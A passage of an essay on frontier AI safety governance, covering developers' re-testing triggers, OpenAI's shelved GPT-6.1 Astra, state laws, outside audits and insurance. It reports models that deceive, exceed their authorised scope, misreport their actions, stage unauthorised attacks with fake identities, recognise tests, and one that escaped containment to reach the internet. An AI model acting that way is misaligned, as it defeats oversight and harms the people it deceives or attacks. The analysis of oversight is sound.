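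Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped both triggers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

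The policy doesn't define "significantly". Anthropic had begun moving away from fixed tests in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed so often. By February 2026 it said that judging whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A precise trigger is little use if nobody can measure what it refers to, and Anthropic had called even effective compute an open research question. Still, two employees looking at the same test results could have agreed on whether a model had passed the fourfold mark more easily than they could agree on what counts as "significantly".

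The rewrite also weakened the consequences of a bad result. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new policy commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

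### What prompts new tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them.

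OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes one such decision, from September 2026. An early assessment had suggested that its Astra model might reach Critical in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it made Astra the first model it rated Critical. OpenAI had already said in August that the original version of its framework was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

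OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that at least every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if post-training (training after the initial stage, including fine-tuning) changes a model's capabilities, or if new integrations increase the risk. These rules closely follow the EU's Code of Practice.

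The earliest trigger comes during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions relied instead on regular "early warning" tests. The company sets the alert level low enough that a model should reach it before becoming dangerous.

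| Framework | What triggers new work | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "4x or more in Effective Compute" | Ability, expressed as compute |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Six months’ worth of finetuning" | Time |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Time |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A "significantly more capable" model | Judgement about ability |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Reaching High or Critical, which requires stronger safeguards | Ability |
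| OpenAI, 2026 | Six months, changed capabilities or riskier integrations | Time and judgement |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Compute and time |

Most of these triggers respond to a model becoming more capable. An update that made a model more deceptive or more flattering but no more capable might not trigger re-testing, even though deception stopped OpenAI's best-known cancelled release.

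### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

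Cancelling the launch of Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI. The decision came the day before the company's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). In April 2025, OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts, so the cancellation is evidence that its tests now have more influence on its release decisions.

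Comparing a new model with its predecessor is sensible, and the FDA recommends it for medical devices, but the predecessor here, GPT-6 Astra, was a poor standard of safety. Jackson cites a report released the same day by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. A new model could match GPT-6 Astra on every test and still be unsafe, so a developer also needs a minimum standard that doesn't change with each release.

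OpenAI said it would build future GPT-6 models on the same base model while it worked on the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than ten weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. If the new model does share that base, OpenAI did roughly what a welding shop does when a weld fails its test: change something and weld another test coupon. Unlike steel, a model can learn the test, so a retrained model needs to be evaluated again on scenarios that weren't used in the retraining.

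### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, that a model must now pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Two months earlier, it had called them an "aspirational north star" and warned that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

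These procedures followed a containment failure in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

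The review between research and staff use covers a risk that a certificate for release would miss, since a model can do damage before any customer sees it. One advantage of a safety case over a list of test scores is that the developer has to explain why the results mean the model is safe, so a reader can see which changes would undermine the argument. However, the developer making that argument also wants to sell the model.

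The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which sits outside the company's management, has the power to block a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Jackson argues that private companies shouldn't make this kind of decision, because each has strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market. The GPT-6.1 decision shows that a developer will sometimes hold a model back despite those reasons, but a struggling competitor with the same test results might decide differently.

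### What California and New York require

How well voluntary rules work depends on the companies that adopt them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has made parts of the frameworks legally binding. According to the website TensorFeed, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, along with the original training.

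Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, because the law doesn't list the changes that count as a substantial modification.

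Each company therefore writes its own list of essential variables. It must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. This makes it harder for a developer to abandon its rules quietly, but nobody has to approve the rules or the report. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with its poor test results, as long as the company disclosed what the law required.

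The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 came closer to setting a standard for release, because it would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it into line with California's law, and the ban was dropped. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires similar reports for new and substantially modified models. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

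No US federal rule requires a developer to get a general-purpose model certified before release. The FDA authorises medical devices that use such models, but not the models themselves. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI says it wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. In the meantime, it has backed two California bills, SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

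### A design for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for outside checks. Independent experts would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and judge the developers' practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

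The auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use and how it makes safety decisions. ASME likewise certifies a manufacturer's quality system and also requires tests of its welds. The auditors would need access to the models' internals, training processes, and records of computing use and governance. They would also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, some auditors might read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises.

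Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how much trust to put in it:

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
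| AAL-3 | A fuller assessment that takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving them about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, nobody can yet rule out the AI equivalent of a firm that invents its welding records.

An audit's findings could become misleading "within days or weeks" because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one fails. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture periodically, since these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's settings and its responses through the developer interface.

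Of the proposals, this comes closest to Section IX's essential variables, and it leaves less to a developer's judgement than words like "significantly" or "substantially" do. It works best for assumptions that software can check, such as "the system prompt is the one we tested". An assumption like "the model doesn't recognise our tests" may be just as important, but no monitor can reliably detect when it stops being true.

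OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will work on OpenAI's premises to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a process for settling disputes. They are voluntary, so OpenAI could end them.

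### Licensed regulators and insurers

Someone has to make companies hire auditors, and *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes one way to do this. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of a given kind of harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight, which should help the rules keep up with the technology.

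The regulators might also compete by being lenient. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would check each regulator's results and could take away its licence. That should work for frequent harms, because a regulator whose clients keep causing them would stand out. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because a lax regulator and a strict one could both go ten years without a catastrophe, and the government would have no outcomes to compare.

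Insurers have a more direct reason to be strict, since they pay for accidents. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and many Authorized Inspectors still work for insurers. Insurers also founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory tests samples of a product and lets the maker put the laboratory's mark on the rest. Its inspectors also visit factories to check that the goods still match the sample, much as a production test plate checks a qualified procedure.

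Trout and colleagues propose a similar system for AI agents, in which an independent body would write detailed standards and accredit auditors. Insurers would use a company's audit results and evaluation scores to decide whether to cover it and at what price. Insurers would also pool their incident records, which would help with a weakness of the FDA's change plans, under which one maker doesn't automatically learn from another's mistake.

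The insurers' usual method, setting prices from past claims, doesn't suit AI. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. Over two years, that is six doublings:

2^6 = 64

Claims from two years ago would thus involve agents that could handle tasks only a sixty-fourth as long as today's agents can. The proposal therefore relies on current evaluations, but this makes the insurer's price only as accurate as the evaluation. If a test missed deception, a deceptive agent would be cheap to insure.

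Boiler explosions were also mostly separate events, whereas three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, so one bad update could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Trout and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance can't cover the largest disasters. They suggest government support and a mutual insurer owned by the model developers it covers. Insurers would thus have good reason to police faulty AI customer service agents, but much less reason to worry about a catastrophe whose costs their policies exclude.

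### Too few assessors, and who pays them

Few people have the skills to assess a frontier model, and AI developers want to hire them too. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with several grades and specialties, which would let organisations combine their staff when none has all the expertise needed. This would make better use of the people available but wouldn't quickly produce many more, which is a good reason to start with the handful of leading developers.

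Payment is a harder problem, because a strict auditor may lose business if developers choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation. Anthropic's policy for outside reviewers goes further on financial ties. A reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and success shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

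Anthropic requires such a review in only two cases, though. One is when a Risk Report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outsider couldn't judge its conclusions. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests a review. Otherwise, outside review is a goal.

Many of the people behind these proposals would benefit from them. Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, and the other contributors include staff of organisations that assess or certify products. Trout works for a company that insures AI. They may well be right, but a government that adopts their ideas should expect pressure to require more audits and insurance than necessary.

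Critics can also argue that standards for AI are too immature to certify against. Leveson's example of N-version programming shows the risk, because agencies certified software based on a method that turned out to be doubtful. Even without a mature standard, an auditor can usefully check whether a company did what it promised in its own framework. Anthropic plans to commission such a procedural review about once a year. The review would show whether the company had published its reports and followed its approval process, but not whether its models were safe.

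Finally, outside certification takes time. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment within 30 days, and less than ten weeks passed between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2. A full review of every update would slow developers considerably and could delay repairs. Brundage and colleagues' mix of periodic audits, reviews of major changes and automated monitoring would avoid most of this delay. Developers would still have to wait when a new model differed greatly from the last one, which is when the delay is easiest to justify.
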